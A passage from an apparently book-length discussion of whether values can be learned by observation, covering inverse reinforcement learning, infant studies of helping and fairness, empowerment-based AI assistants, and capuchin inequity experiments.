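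They conclude that observation can't supply the "normative assumptions" an observer needs about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting rationally. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions, though they didn't necessarily get them through language. Evolution could have given children the expectation that people usually do what serves their goals, and that alone would rule out the perverse neighbour.

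It would not deal with subtler failures, such as a smoker who wants to quit. Observers also often have to learn from people who are still learning themselves, as children do when they watch each other. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that an observer will learn the learner's preferences in some settings, and proves that no such guarantee is possible in others.

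### When the observer and the actor see different situations

Suppose the bakery is in a courtyard that Alice can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, some with light blue notches that walkers could pass through. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated every block as solid. The researchers put each kind of walker in three mazes. A walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches could reach pink in only one maze, and went to yellow in the other two.

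A standard algorithm, which assumed that everyone knew about the notches, inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. A second algorithm evaluated combinations of a reward and a construal (the simplified version of the situation that a person uses when planning) and correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink. The best evidence came from the one maze where both goals were reachable without notches, because the walker chose pink there.

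The researchers then showed 100 people replays of the same routes and asked them whether each walker had realised they could use the notches and whether the walker preferred pink.

| Walker | People who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

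People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the second algorithm's and at 0.76 with the standard one's. With only four kinds of walker, these correlations don't mean much on their own. The 70% figure is more informative, because the standard algorithm got that case wrong and most people got it right.

However, the participants learned two things from written instructions rather than by watching: walkers might not notice the notches, and each walker would always go to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. An observer needs these assumptions to solve the problem. The experiment shows that people can use them, but not that they would have thought of them unprompted.

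It is also debatable whether the experiment is about concepts. Alice has the concept of an unlocked building and is only missing a fact about this one. The maze is closer to being about concepts, since some walkers treat light and dark squares as the same kind. A clearer case is a child who judges the amount of juice by the height of the glass. If she grabs the tall glass, an adult may conclude that she likes tall glasses, when she actually wants more juice.

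An observer can also misread behaviour by failing to consider what people know or believe. An observer without the concept of belief might conclude that a mistaken witness wants to mislead the court. Rane and colleagues mention people who do not claim financial support because they have never heard of it. A system that ignored this possibility would infer that they didn't want the money.

Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how bad such mistakes can get. The limit is proportional to the largest possible reward and to how much the person's picture of the situation differs from the real one. It also includes the factor γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can have a large effect when people plan far ahead.

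### Learning values from similar cases

A learner that groups actions as people do may also need fewer corrections. If a robot steals a sweet and its owner objects, the robot should become less willing to steal money, not just less willing to touch sweets. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*.

In one study, researchers had people rate 50 actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. They then collected judgments from 20 language models of how similar the actions were, and built a simple learning agent around each model's judgments. Each agent repeatedly chose from 25 of the actions, received rewards based on the human ratings, and was then tested on the other 25.

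While learning, agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's chose fewer actions that people rated as immoral, and they also did better on new actions. Results were similar for the other scales, except that human-like judgments did not significantly help agents predict how difficult new actions were. Human-like judgments don't help with every task. They were not the best choice when the reward was just the number of characters in a description.

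But the "actions" were all short written descriptions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." The agents never saw anyone act, and as with the stories about integrity, whoever wrote the descriptions had already picked out what mattered. The study therefore supports the claim that sharing people's sense of similarity makes their values easier to learn, but it leaves open whether a learner could get that sense from watching.

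### A rule from a single act

So far, the observer has been trying to find out what one person wants, but values also include norms, which are rules about what anyone should do. Philosophers often credit David Hume with the point that we cannot deduce how people ought to act from how they do act. Yet three-year-olds seem to infer norms from behaviour quite readily.

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each. An adult took some objects out of a bag and did something pointless with them, such as pushing one along with a piece of wood. The adult demonstrated the action to some children, while others saw a stranger do it deliberately at the next table, and others saw the stranger do it by accident. A puppet that had been "asleep" then moved the object in a different way. In the second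 experiment, the objects were rubbish from a rubbish bag, so that nothing about them suggested a correct use.

The table shows how many times out of four the average child protested, for example by telling the puppet it was doing it wrong.

| | Demonstrated to the child | Done deliberately nearby | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Second experiment, with rubbish | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

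Children protested more after deliberate actions than after accidents, although no adult had told them there was a rule. Whether the adult had been teaching them made no significant difference. The warm-up games had encouraged the children to correct the puppet, but did so equally in all three conditions.

The effect was modest. Even after a deliberate action with the rubbish, the average child let the puppet carry on at least three times out of four, though some may have been too shy to object. The experiment also involved some language, since the adult in the accident condition said "Oops!", which helped to mark the action as an accident. And the children had already heard several years of talk about rules, so we can't tell whether a child without language would make the same inference.

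The rule the children inferred did not exist. The tendency to infer rules helps a child learn real norms quickly, but it gives her no way to distinguish them from one person's odd habit, or to know whether breaking a norm would hurt anyone or just look strange.

### How examples narrow a rule

A single act is compatible with many rules, so a learner has to decide how broadly a rule applies. If a child's parents scold her for making a mess, the rule might be only that she must not make messes, or it might also require her to clean up other people's. Suppose there are four ways to break the narrow rule and twelve ways to break the broad one, including those four.

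The child has seen her parents scold someone three times, always for making a mess. If each scolding was for a random violation of the real rule, each example had a 1 in 4 chance of occurring under the narrow rule and a 1 in 12 chance under the broad one. Each example is therefore three times as likely under the narrow rule, and all three together are 27 times as likely (3 × 3 × 3). If she thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 96% confident in the narrow one.

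This is the size principle, which psychologists first used to explain how people learn words. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* gives the example of hearing someone call three Dalmatians "feps". If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three were Dalmatians. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the principle can also explain how people learn subtle moral distinctions from little evidence, without an innate moral grammar or a special emotional response for each distinction.

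The calculation depends heavily on where the examples come from. If nobody in the house ever leaves someone else's mess lying around, the parents never get the chance to scold anyone for it. Both rules then predict the three scoldings equally well, so the factor of 27 disappears. But if the child once sees her father walk past her brother's muddy boots and nobody minds, that is strong evidence against the broad rule.

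Someone also has to mark the examples as violations, and a scolding, like a stern look, can leave the child unsure what they did wrong.

### What absence cannot tell us

A family that never eats snails may have a religion that forbids it, may find snails disgusting, or may never have thought of snails as food. A standard algorithm would give eating snails a low reward in all three cases.

The third possibility is especially troublesome because the algorithm treats snails as an option the family considered and rejected. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that mistakes about which options people have in mind can be catastrophic for the inference.

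An observer could learn more by offering the family some snails. If they have never considered eating snails, they might try one. If they find snails disgusting, they would probably refuse but let a guest eat them. If they think nobody should eat snails, they might also object to the guest eating them, much as the three-year-olds objected to the puppet. So behaviour can distinguish the three cases, but only once somebody eats a snail.

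This is a particular problem for the most important rules, because people rarely break them in front of children. A child may see dozens of reactions to spilled milk and none to forgery, so if she had to learn from reactions alone, she would know more about minor rules than about important ones.

People also need some policy for acts that nobody has mentioned. In *Rational rules*, Nichols gives an account of how people come to believe that whatever is not expressly prohibited is permitted. This policy is sensible for someone who has heard a reasonably complete list of rules, but risky for someone who has only watched, because she can't tell whether there is no rule against an act or she just hasn't seen evidence of one.

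### How much one sentence would settle

If the child's mother says, "You don't have to clean up other people's messes," she directly denies the broad rule. The strength of this evidence depends on how far the child can trust her. If her mother would say it 95% of the time when it is true and 5% when it is false, the sentence favours the narrow rule by 19 to 1. That is stronger evidence than two well-chosen examples (9 to 1) but weaker than three (27 to 1).

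A sentence helps somewhat when a child is choosing between two rules already in mind, but it helps much more with cases that examples don't reach. A guest who is told "Our religion forbids it" learns why the family doesn't eat snails without anyone having to break the rule. If Alice says, "I wanted to go to the bakery, but I couldn't get in," she reveals both what she prefers and what she believes, which the observer in the maze needed several routes and some instructions to work out. A sentence can also suggest a possibility the listener had never considered, as the instructions about the notches may have done.

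Speaking is also behaviour, however, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. The perverse neighbour who always does the opposite of what would serve his goals would presumably also tell you he wishes you well. To learn anything from what people say, a listener has to assume they usually mean it.

Sentences also depend on shared concepts. Rane and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which. The child has an everyday version of this problem when her parents tell her not to make a mess. She still has to find out whether finger painting counts, and she may learn that faster from their faces when they see the table than from a definition of "mess".

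## Helpfulness

To help someone is to act in order to advance one of their goals. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) uses nearly this definition, in which a helpful agent has the goal of bringing about whatever the other agent's goal is. Someone can help a cyclist by opening a gate, finding her glove or keeping quiet while she reads a map. These acts look nothing alike, but each advances one of her goals.

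Helping is easy to confuse with obeying, pleasing and benefiting. Suppose a cook making a cake asks for salt when she means sugar. An assistant who hands her the sugar helps her without obeying her. Praising a student's weak essay may please him, but it won't help him pass. A dentist who fills a screaming toddler's tooth benefits the toddler but doesn't help with the toddler's only goal, which is to leave.

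Helping isn't always good. Someone who holds a ladder steady for a burglar is helping him, though few people would praise it. So a learner who can recognise helping must still learn which goals deserve help before she has the value people call helpfulness.

### The climber on the hill

The best-known evidence that infants recognise helping comes from a puppet show. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a climber that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. A helper then bumped the climber up the hill, or a hinderer bumped it down. Given a choice between the two, the infants tended to reach for the helper.

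An infant could make this choice without any idea of helping. She might like things that push upwards, or things that continue a movement she has already seen. The climber also bounced at the top of the hill, and in 2012 Scarf and colleagues offered evidence that infants may have liked whichever puppet they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin replied in *An Eye on Animacy and Intention*.

The original researchers had anticipated some of this and ran control shows in which the characters made similar movements but pushed an object that had no goals. Infants showed no preference, though a general liking for upward pushes would have produced one. But as Hamlin and colleagues acknowledge, infants might respond to such simple cues only when the thing being pushed seems alive.

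A much larger study has since cast doubt on the preference itself. For the ManyBabies project, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. When the show had a climber, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper. When it had an inanimate object instead, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance, or from the other.

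The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. In their corrected analysis, infants' choices did not depend overall on whether they had habituated, meaning that they had watched until their interest faded. The researchers had first reported that infants who habituated were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher, which might have suggested that the others had not taken in enough of the show. *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) explains that this effect came only from the shows with an inanimate object. The researchers' main conclusions did not change.

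### Telling helpers from hinderers

An infant might be able to tell helpers from hinderers without preferring either. *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether infants use this distinction to predict what will happen next.

In one study, 14- and 15-month-olds watched animations in which a yellow ball tried to push a boulder up a hill and grunted when it failed. One character helped by pushing the ball and the boulder to the top, and another hindered by pushing them to the bottom. In a new scene, the ball wanted to jump onto a platform, but a wall blocked its path. Sometimes the helper moved the wall aside, and sometimes the hinderer did.

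Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. The 52 infants in this experiment looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer moved the wall, and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did. They apparently expected the helper to help again, even though moving a wall aside looks no more like pushing a ball uphill than like pushing it downhill. This suggests that infants can connect acts of helping that have little visible in common, even when no word labels them.

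In a second experiment, another 52 infants saw the same two characters move the wall for somebody new. The infants looked for about the same time in both cases (19.4 and 19.6 seconds). They seem to have learned that the helper would help the ball, but not that it was helpful in general. This may have been sensible, since they had seen it help only one character in one situation.

These infants were at least three months older than those in the ManyBabies study, so the experiments don't show that younger infants can tell helping from hindering.

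Children of 14 months also help people themselves. Pepe and colleagues cite studies by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, published in 2006 and 2007, in which young children did things like open a door for someone holding magazines. To do this, a child has to notice what the adult is trying to do and find an action that would make it possible. She can't just copy the adult, who is not opening the door. It is less clear whether she helps because she cares about the adult's goal or because she enjoys opening doors and getting a smile.

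### What a single push reveals

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, turned the definition of helping into a formula. If one character pushes another, the pusher's reward is

R(pusher) = ρ × E[R(other)] − cost of the action

Here E[R(other)] is the reward the pusher expects the other character to get, and ρ is how much the pusher cares about it. A helper's ρ is positive, a hinderer's is negative, and an indifferent character's is zero.

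The observer infers the goal behind an action, as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that here one character's reward depends on another's.

Suppose reaching the top of the hill is worth 4 to the climber, being pushed down is worth −4, and any push subtracts 1 from the pusher's reward. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. If ρ, the weight the pusher gives to the climber's reward, is 1 for a helper and −1 for a hinderer, a helper who pushes the climber up gets 4 − 1 = 3, while a hinderer who does the same gets −4 − 1 = −5.

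If pushers follow the same noisy choice rule as Alice did when buying coffee, again with σ = 1, a helper pushes up with probability e³ / (e³ + e⁻⁵ + e⁰), or about 0.952.

| Pusher | Reward for pushing up | Reward for pushing down | Reward for doing nothing | Probability of pushing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.952 |
| Indifferent | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.212 |
| Hinderer | −5 | 3 | 0 | 0.0003 |

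If the observer first considers all three kinds of pusher equally likely, it can apply Bayes' rule by dividing each probability in the last column by their sum. After one upward push, the probability that the pusher is a helper is 0.952 / 1.165, or about 0.82. The probability is about 0.18 for an indifferent pusher and close to zero for a hinderer. A second upward push would make the observer 95% confident that the pusher is a helper.

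If the climber instead wanted to go down, the rewards for helpers and hinderers would swap, so the same upward push would make the observer 82% confident that the pusher is a hinderer.

An observer who thinks the climber is equally likely to want to go up or down would give helper and hinderer a probability of 0.41 each. From the push, the observer could infer that the pusher probably cares what happens to the climber, but not whether it wishes the climber well. To find that out, the observer has to watch what the climber does when nobody is pushing it. This only works if the climber generally tries to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify that assumption.

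### Goals compared with visible cues

Ullman and colleagues tested their model against the judgements of 20 adults. The adults watched 24 animations of a large and a small character in a maze containing a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The large character could push both the boulder and the small character. The researchers stopped each animation at several points and asked whether the large character wanted to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small character or hinder it.

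They also built a rival model that used ten visible cues, such as how far apart the characters were and whether that distance had changed. It learned from the participants' answers how much weight to give each cue. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements.

| Goal of the large character | Model that infers goals | Model that uses visible cues |
|---|---|---|
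| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues were slightly better at predicting when people would say the character wanted the flower or the tree, but much worse at predicting when they would say it was helping or hindering. They also transferred poorly. When the researchers fitted the cue model to animations without a boulder and tested it on animations with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. A character can help by pushing someone along, clearing the path or stepping aside, and someone who has learned what one of these looks like may not recognise the others.

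The more successful model used only visible information about the characters' positions and movements and the layout of the maze, combined with the assumption that characters pursue their goals fairly efficiently. Helping is therefore a good candidate for a value concept that learners can ground in perception, even though acts of helping don't look alike.

However, the experiment doesn't show that people would form this concept without language, because the participants were adults and the researchers gave them "help" and "hinder" as possible answers.

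The model also failed to classify some ordinary help as helping. In one animation, the small character was already close to the flower when the large one pushed it a step nearer and left. People saw this as helping, but the model didn't classify it that way, because the small character would probably have reached the flower anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues note that people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to be reached, which their model also can't explain.

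Both characters in the maze knew where everything was, but helpers often have to find out what someone wants. Hamlin and colleagues tested whether 10-month-olds take this into account. A lion puppet repeatedly chose one of two toys. Doors then blocked its way to both, and two elephants took turns lifting a door. One opened the way to the toy the lion had chosen before, and the other to the toy it had not.

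The researchers used three versions of the scene. In the first, the elephants saw the lion choose between toys. In the second, they were absent when it chose, so neither could have known which toy it preferred, and an infant who understood this would have no reason to think that one elephant was trying to be more helpful. In the third, the elephants watched, but the lion had only one toy to take, so taking it revealed nothing about its preference. The elephants lifted the doors in the same way in all three versions, so if infants preferred one elephant only in the first, the look of the lifting could not explain it.

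Hamlin and colleagues report evidence that infants consider what helpers know and want. But this study, like the hill study, measured which puppet infants chose. The hill study's result did not hold up in a much larger sample, so this more complicated study needs a large replication too.

### Helping without knowing the goal

A machine that helps people usually has to work out what they want. Engineers have tried to avoid this by building assistants that increase a person's ability to affect what happens, whatever that person's goals are. Researchers measure this ability with a quantity called empowerment.

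In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations a person can bring about within a given time. Someone who can reach eight rooms in that time has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 8 is 2³. If an assistant unlocks a door that lets her reach eight more, her empowerment rises to 4 bits. More generally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting situation, where mutual information measures how much one can learn about either from the other.

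*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates several doors. The robot should open the doors that let a person reach new places, without guessing where she wants to go. Opening a door too small for her, or a second door to a place she can already reach, would not empower her.

They compared this approach with inferring the person's goal, using a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped the person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. The table gives the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side. The step counts include only successful attempts.

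| How the assistant chose what to do | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Inferred the goal from every space in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the goal was faster when the assistant had the right candidate goals. When it didn't, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further information about what she wanted. The empowering assistant avoided this because blocking a space would reduce the person's options.

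Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play a game in which they landed a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot could change their controls but could not see the flags. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one trained partly to increase empowerment, which the researchers estimated from how widely the lander's possible positions varied. The second copilot mostly kept the craft steady, which made the craft easier to steer.

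When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented people from landing, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one cannot. But people often want to use up their options, for example by finishing a job or choosing a house.

Empowerment is hard to calculate in complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a method that learns to estimate how much a person's actions influence what happens later. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on simple artificial tasks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

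*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. To find where to stop, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of existing code. If four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.73 after three pieces and 0.22 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to stop after the third.

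Eighteen people compared this assistant with a strong alternative and preferred it 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The assistant did not need ratings or a statement of what each programmer wanted. But it learned from text people had written, so it is not an example of learning to help from non-linguistic data. The grid and spacecraft examples are closer, though their designers specified what the assistant should maximise.

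Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that empowered a user while a bystander pursued goals nearby. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the environments. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving other people nowhere to meet. This can happen without any intent to obstruct them, because the assistant's objective doesn't include them.

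*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure that combines the power of different people. It defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, so the AI doesn't need to know which goals the person has. This could help protect bystanders, but someone would have to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

The designers also have to decide which situations count as different. The copilot considered only where the spacecraft might end up. A household robot that tracked only the positions of people and objects couldn't distinguish a future in which it had kept someone's secret from one in which it had told the neighbours. If the designers leave out something the person cares about, increasing her empowerment won't protect it.

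More options don't always help, either. A man who is trying to stop drinking may ask a friend to take away the whisky in his cupboard. Removing it slightly reduces the man's empowerment by the usual measure. The friend is still helping him, because the man wants to stop more than he wants to keep the option of drinking.

### Where watching is not enough

A woman runs through a station towards platform 4, but her train leaves from platform 9. A man steps into her path and points the other way. He is helping her catch her train, but an observer who thinks her goal is to reach platform 4 will take him for a hinderer, just as the upward push looks like hindering when the climber wants to go down.

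An observer could learn from watching many travellers that people who run through stations usually want to catch trains. But to recognise what the man is doing, the observer would also have to realise that the woman is mistaken about the platform and that the man knows this. The man could solve the problem at once by saying "It's platform 9", but without words even he has trouble helping her, since she may think he is just in her way.

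It can be just as hard to see what someone wants in the long run. An occupational therapist may watch for ten minutes while a patient struggles to button his shirt. A visitor who buttons it for him looks more helpful, but is hindering him if he wants to regain the use of his hands. Du and colleagues describe a similar choice for a robot, which could clear a blocked hallway for its user or carry her to the other end. Both would help if she only wants to get there, but only clearing the hallway would help if she wants to walk there herself.

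Months of video might show that patients who button their own shirts recover better. It would be less useful for learning whether a particular patient cares more about recovering or about being on time for lunch today. He could answer that in a sentence, though he might sometimes be wrong about what he will want later.

Sometimes the person doesn't yet have the long-term goal. A young child who wants chocolate may show no sign of caring about her teeth. By the definition used here, a parent who refuses her the chocolate is benefiting her, not helping her. The parent may still call it helping because he expects her to want healthy teeth when she is older. To understand this, an observer has to know about tooth decay and think about a goal that only the parent is pursuing, on the child's behalf.

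Knowing what someone wants is also different from having their consent. Suppose a man knows his neighbour wants her hedge trimmed, and while she is on holiday he trims it exactly as she would have. She may still object that he should have asked. A video of the hedge would look the same whether or not he had asked, and a calculation of how far he had advanced her goal would give the same result. People can give some consent without words, such as by holding out an arm for a needle, but a patient who holds out her arm for a blood test has not agreed to an injection. Yang and colleagues' bystanders have a related complaint, since nobody asked them whether they wanted the assistant around.

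Refusing help can be easy to see, as when a toddler pushes her father's hand away from her shoelaces. But people can't refuse help they don't know about. Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his sister secretly pays her rent through a friend, because he knows she would send the money back if she learned it was from him. She wants to stay in her flat, the money lets her do so, and she looks relieved when it arrives. An observer would see that she was helped. To discover that she would refuse the money if she knew its source, the observer would need to know about the quarrel or ask her whether she would take money from her brother.

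## Fairness

A mother can help her daughter reach a biscuit without raising a question of fairness. If her son wants the biscuit too, she has to decide who should get it or how they should share it.

The *Institutes of Justinian*, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, define justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, consider this a very good candidate for a definition of the everyday concept. It leaves open what each person is due, and people have at least five ideas about that:

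- Equality: everyone is due the same amount.
- Desert: people who contributed more are due more.
- Need: people who would suffer more without something are due more of it.
- Reciprocity: people are due a return for what they gave earlier.
- Fair procedure: people are due whatever a fair way of deciding gives them, even if a lottery gives one person everything.

Only equality can be seen in the division itself, by checking whether the shares match. Desert and reciprocity depend on earlier events, which an observer may not have seen. Need is sometimes visible, as when there is one blanket and one of the children is shivering, but a diabetic child who urgently needs sugar may look much like any other child.

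Some procedures are visible too. Surian and colleagues describe an experiment in which two puppets asked for help opening a box. A fair helper made both wait equally long, while an unfair one helped one puppet at once and the other only after it had asked three or five times. Toddlers looked longer at the unfair helper, although both puppets got help in the end. Not all unfair procedures can be recognized by sight, though, because a rigged lottery can look exactly like an honest one.

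### Expecting equal shares

Most of the evidence about fairness in infants comes from how long they look at different ways of dividing items. In Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012), *Do Infants Have a Sense of Fairness?*, 19-month-olds watched an experimenter give two toys or two cookies to a pair of giraffe puppets, either one to each giraffe or both to the same one. Some infants saw giraffes that never moved or spoke. Others saw lively giraffes with the items already in front of them, hidden under covers that the experimenter lifted. Each version had 16 infants.

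In *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) showed 47 infants films of an actor dividing crackers or milk between two people. A screen hid the amounts. The infants then saw still pictures of an equal and an unequal result, followed by the same pictures without the people.

| Scene | Seconds looking at unequal result | Seconds looking at equal result |
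|---|---|---|
| Lively giraffes receive the items | 19.5 | 13.4 |
| Motionless giraffes receive the items | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Covers come off items already there | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Crackers or milk, with people | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Crackers or milk, without people | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The difference was reliable only for the lively giraffes that received items and for the pictures with people. If infants simply liked lopsided pictures, the difference would have appeared in the other scenes too. The covers are especially informative because infants seemed to mind one giraffe having more only when somebody had given it more.

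These controls matter because novelty also affects where infants look. A meta-analysis by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, found that infants respond both to what looks new and to what is conceptually new.

Schmidt and Sommerville also had a stranger ask the infants for a toy. Of the 12 infants who handed over the toy they preferred, 11 had looked longer at the unequal result. Of the 14 who handed over the other toy, 12 had looked longer at the equal one. If longer looking means surprise, fairness surprised the less generous infants. Schmidt and Sommerville suggest that these infants were attending to physical features of the scene. The actor's movement towards the person who got more had lasted 15% longer, so an infant following the movements might have expected unequal amounts. With so few infants, the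 finding that looking and sharing are linked needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Younger infants seem to notice only extreme cases. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, found that 9-month-olds looked longer when one puppet got two cookies and the other got none, but not when one got three and the other got one. Even 4-month-olds reacted to the two-to-nothing split. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues take this as evidence that people are born ready to expect fairness. The rival view is that infants learn from daily life that people usually share things equally. Neither view requires infants to understand words.

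*Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* (Meristo, Szepanski and Strid, 2025) found the effect again in older infants. Fifty-four Swedish 18-month-olds watched a cartoon mouse deliver four bananas to two monkeys, then saw a three-to-one and a two-to-two split side by side. Thirty-five (65%) looked longer at the unequal split. How much their parents talked about thoughts, wishes and feelings made no detectable difference. The 12 who went to preschool showed a stronger effect, perhaps because they had seen more snacks shared out, but this group is small and their families may have differed in other ways.

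No meta-analysis has settled how large the effect is. In an informal analysis, *Prosocial evaluation*, Tan (2024) estimated an average effect of 0.57 standard deviations for looking-time studies, but these included studies of helping and giving as well as fairness. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and found that 64% preferred characters who helped, comforted or acted fairly. Larger studies found smaller effects, as one might expect from the ManyBabies result on helping. That analysis also measured which characters infants like, and an infant could expect equal shares without liking the people who provide them.

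### When only one person works

Sloane and colleagues ran a second experiment with 54 infants aged about 21 months. An experimenter asked two women to put away some toys, then left. Either both women tidied up, or one did all the work while the other played. The experimenter came back, inspected the women's toy boxes and gave each woman a sticker.

| | Seconds looking when one woman worked | Seconds looking when both worked |
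|---|---|---|
| Experimenter promised stickers | 58.4 | 30.2 |
| Experimenter made no promise | 66.9 | 38.3 |
| Promise, but she could not see into the boxes | 33.9 | 38.8 |

The experimenter always gave each woman one sticker. Infants seemed to expect this when both women had worked, and they looked almost twice as long when only one had. This difference disappeared when the experimenter could not have known who had done the work. So the infants apparently considered both what had happened earlier and what the experimenter knew about it.

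Each figure is the average for only nine infants. The experiment also involved speech, as the experimenter told the women that it was time to clean up and later praised them for a good job. The infants may also have learned from daily life that stickers go to people who tidy up, and Sloane and colleagues accept that infants might have picked up such rules by watching. But another study found a similar result. University of Auckland's *Infants as young as 17 months expect fairness and equity* (2018) describes a study in which puppets helped themselves to sweets, and infants looked longer when the puppet that had done more work took fewer.

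Expecting people to share fairly is also different from thinking they ought to. In Meristo and Surian (2014), *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, 10-month-olds saw a cartoon character hit or rob somebody who had earlier shared things fairly or unfairly. They looked longer when the victim had shared unfairly. Meristo and Surian conclude that infants evaluate people by how they share, and that the foundations of this ability do not depend on parents' feedback or on language.

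The infants clearly told the two victims apart, but it is harder to say what they thought of them. Meristo and colleagues read the result as a sign that infants expect unfair people to be punished. But in the giraffe experiment, longer looking was supposed to show that infants did *not* expect what they saw. Meristo and colleagues acknowledge that longer looking does not always mean surprise. If infants may look longer either because they expected an event or because they didn't, looking times alone cannot show that an infant thinks somebody deserved to be hit.

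Young children also don't always act on what they expect of others. Sloane and colleagues describe an experiment by Fehr and others in which 3- and 4-year-olds tended to take two sweets for themselves when they could have taken one and given one to another child.

### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published an experiment in which two capuchin monkeys took turns handing a token to a person in exchange for food. When both got cucumber, they usually cooperated. When one got a grape instead, the other often refused to hand over its token or rejected its cucumber, sometimes by throwing it at the experimenter. The results seemed to disprove Aristotle's belief that animals lack fairness because they lack speech.

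The monkey may have objected to getting less than its neighbour, or it may just have been disappointed to get cucumber when it could see a grape. If it was just disappointed, it should react the same way when the experimenter holds up a grape and gives it to nobody.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) compiles the original data from 23 such studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The table shows its estimates converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the animals were equally likely to refuse in both situations, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of refusing doubled.

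| Comparison | Odds ratio for refusing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does better, compared with all other situations | 1.29 | 0.97–1.72 |
| Better food on show, compared with none on show | 1.67 | 1.11–2.60 |
| Partner does better, compared with better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68–1.41 |

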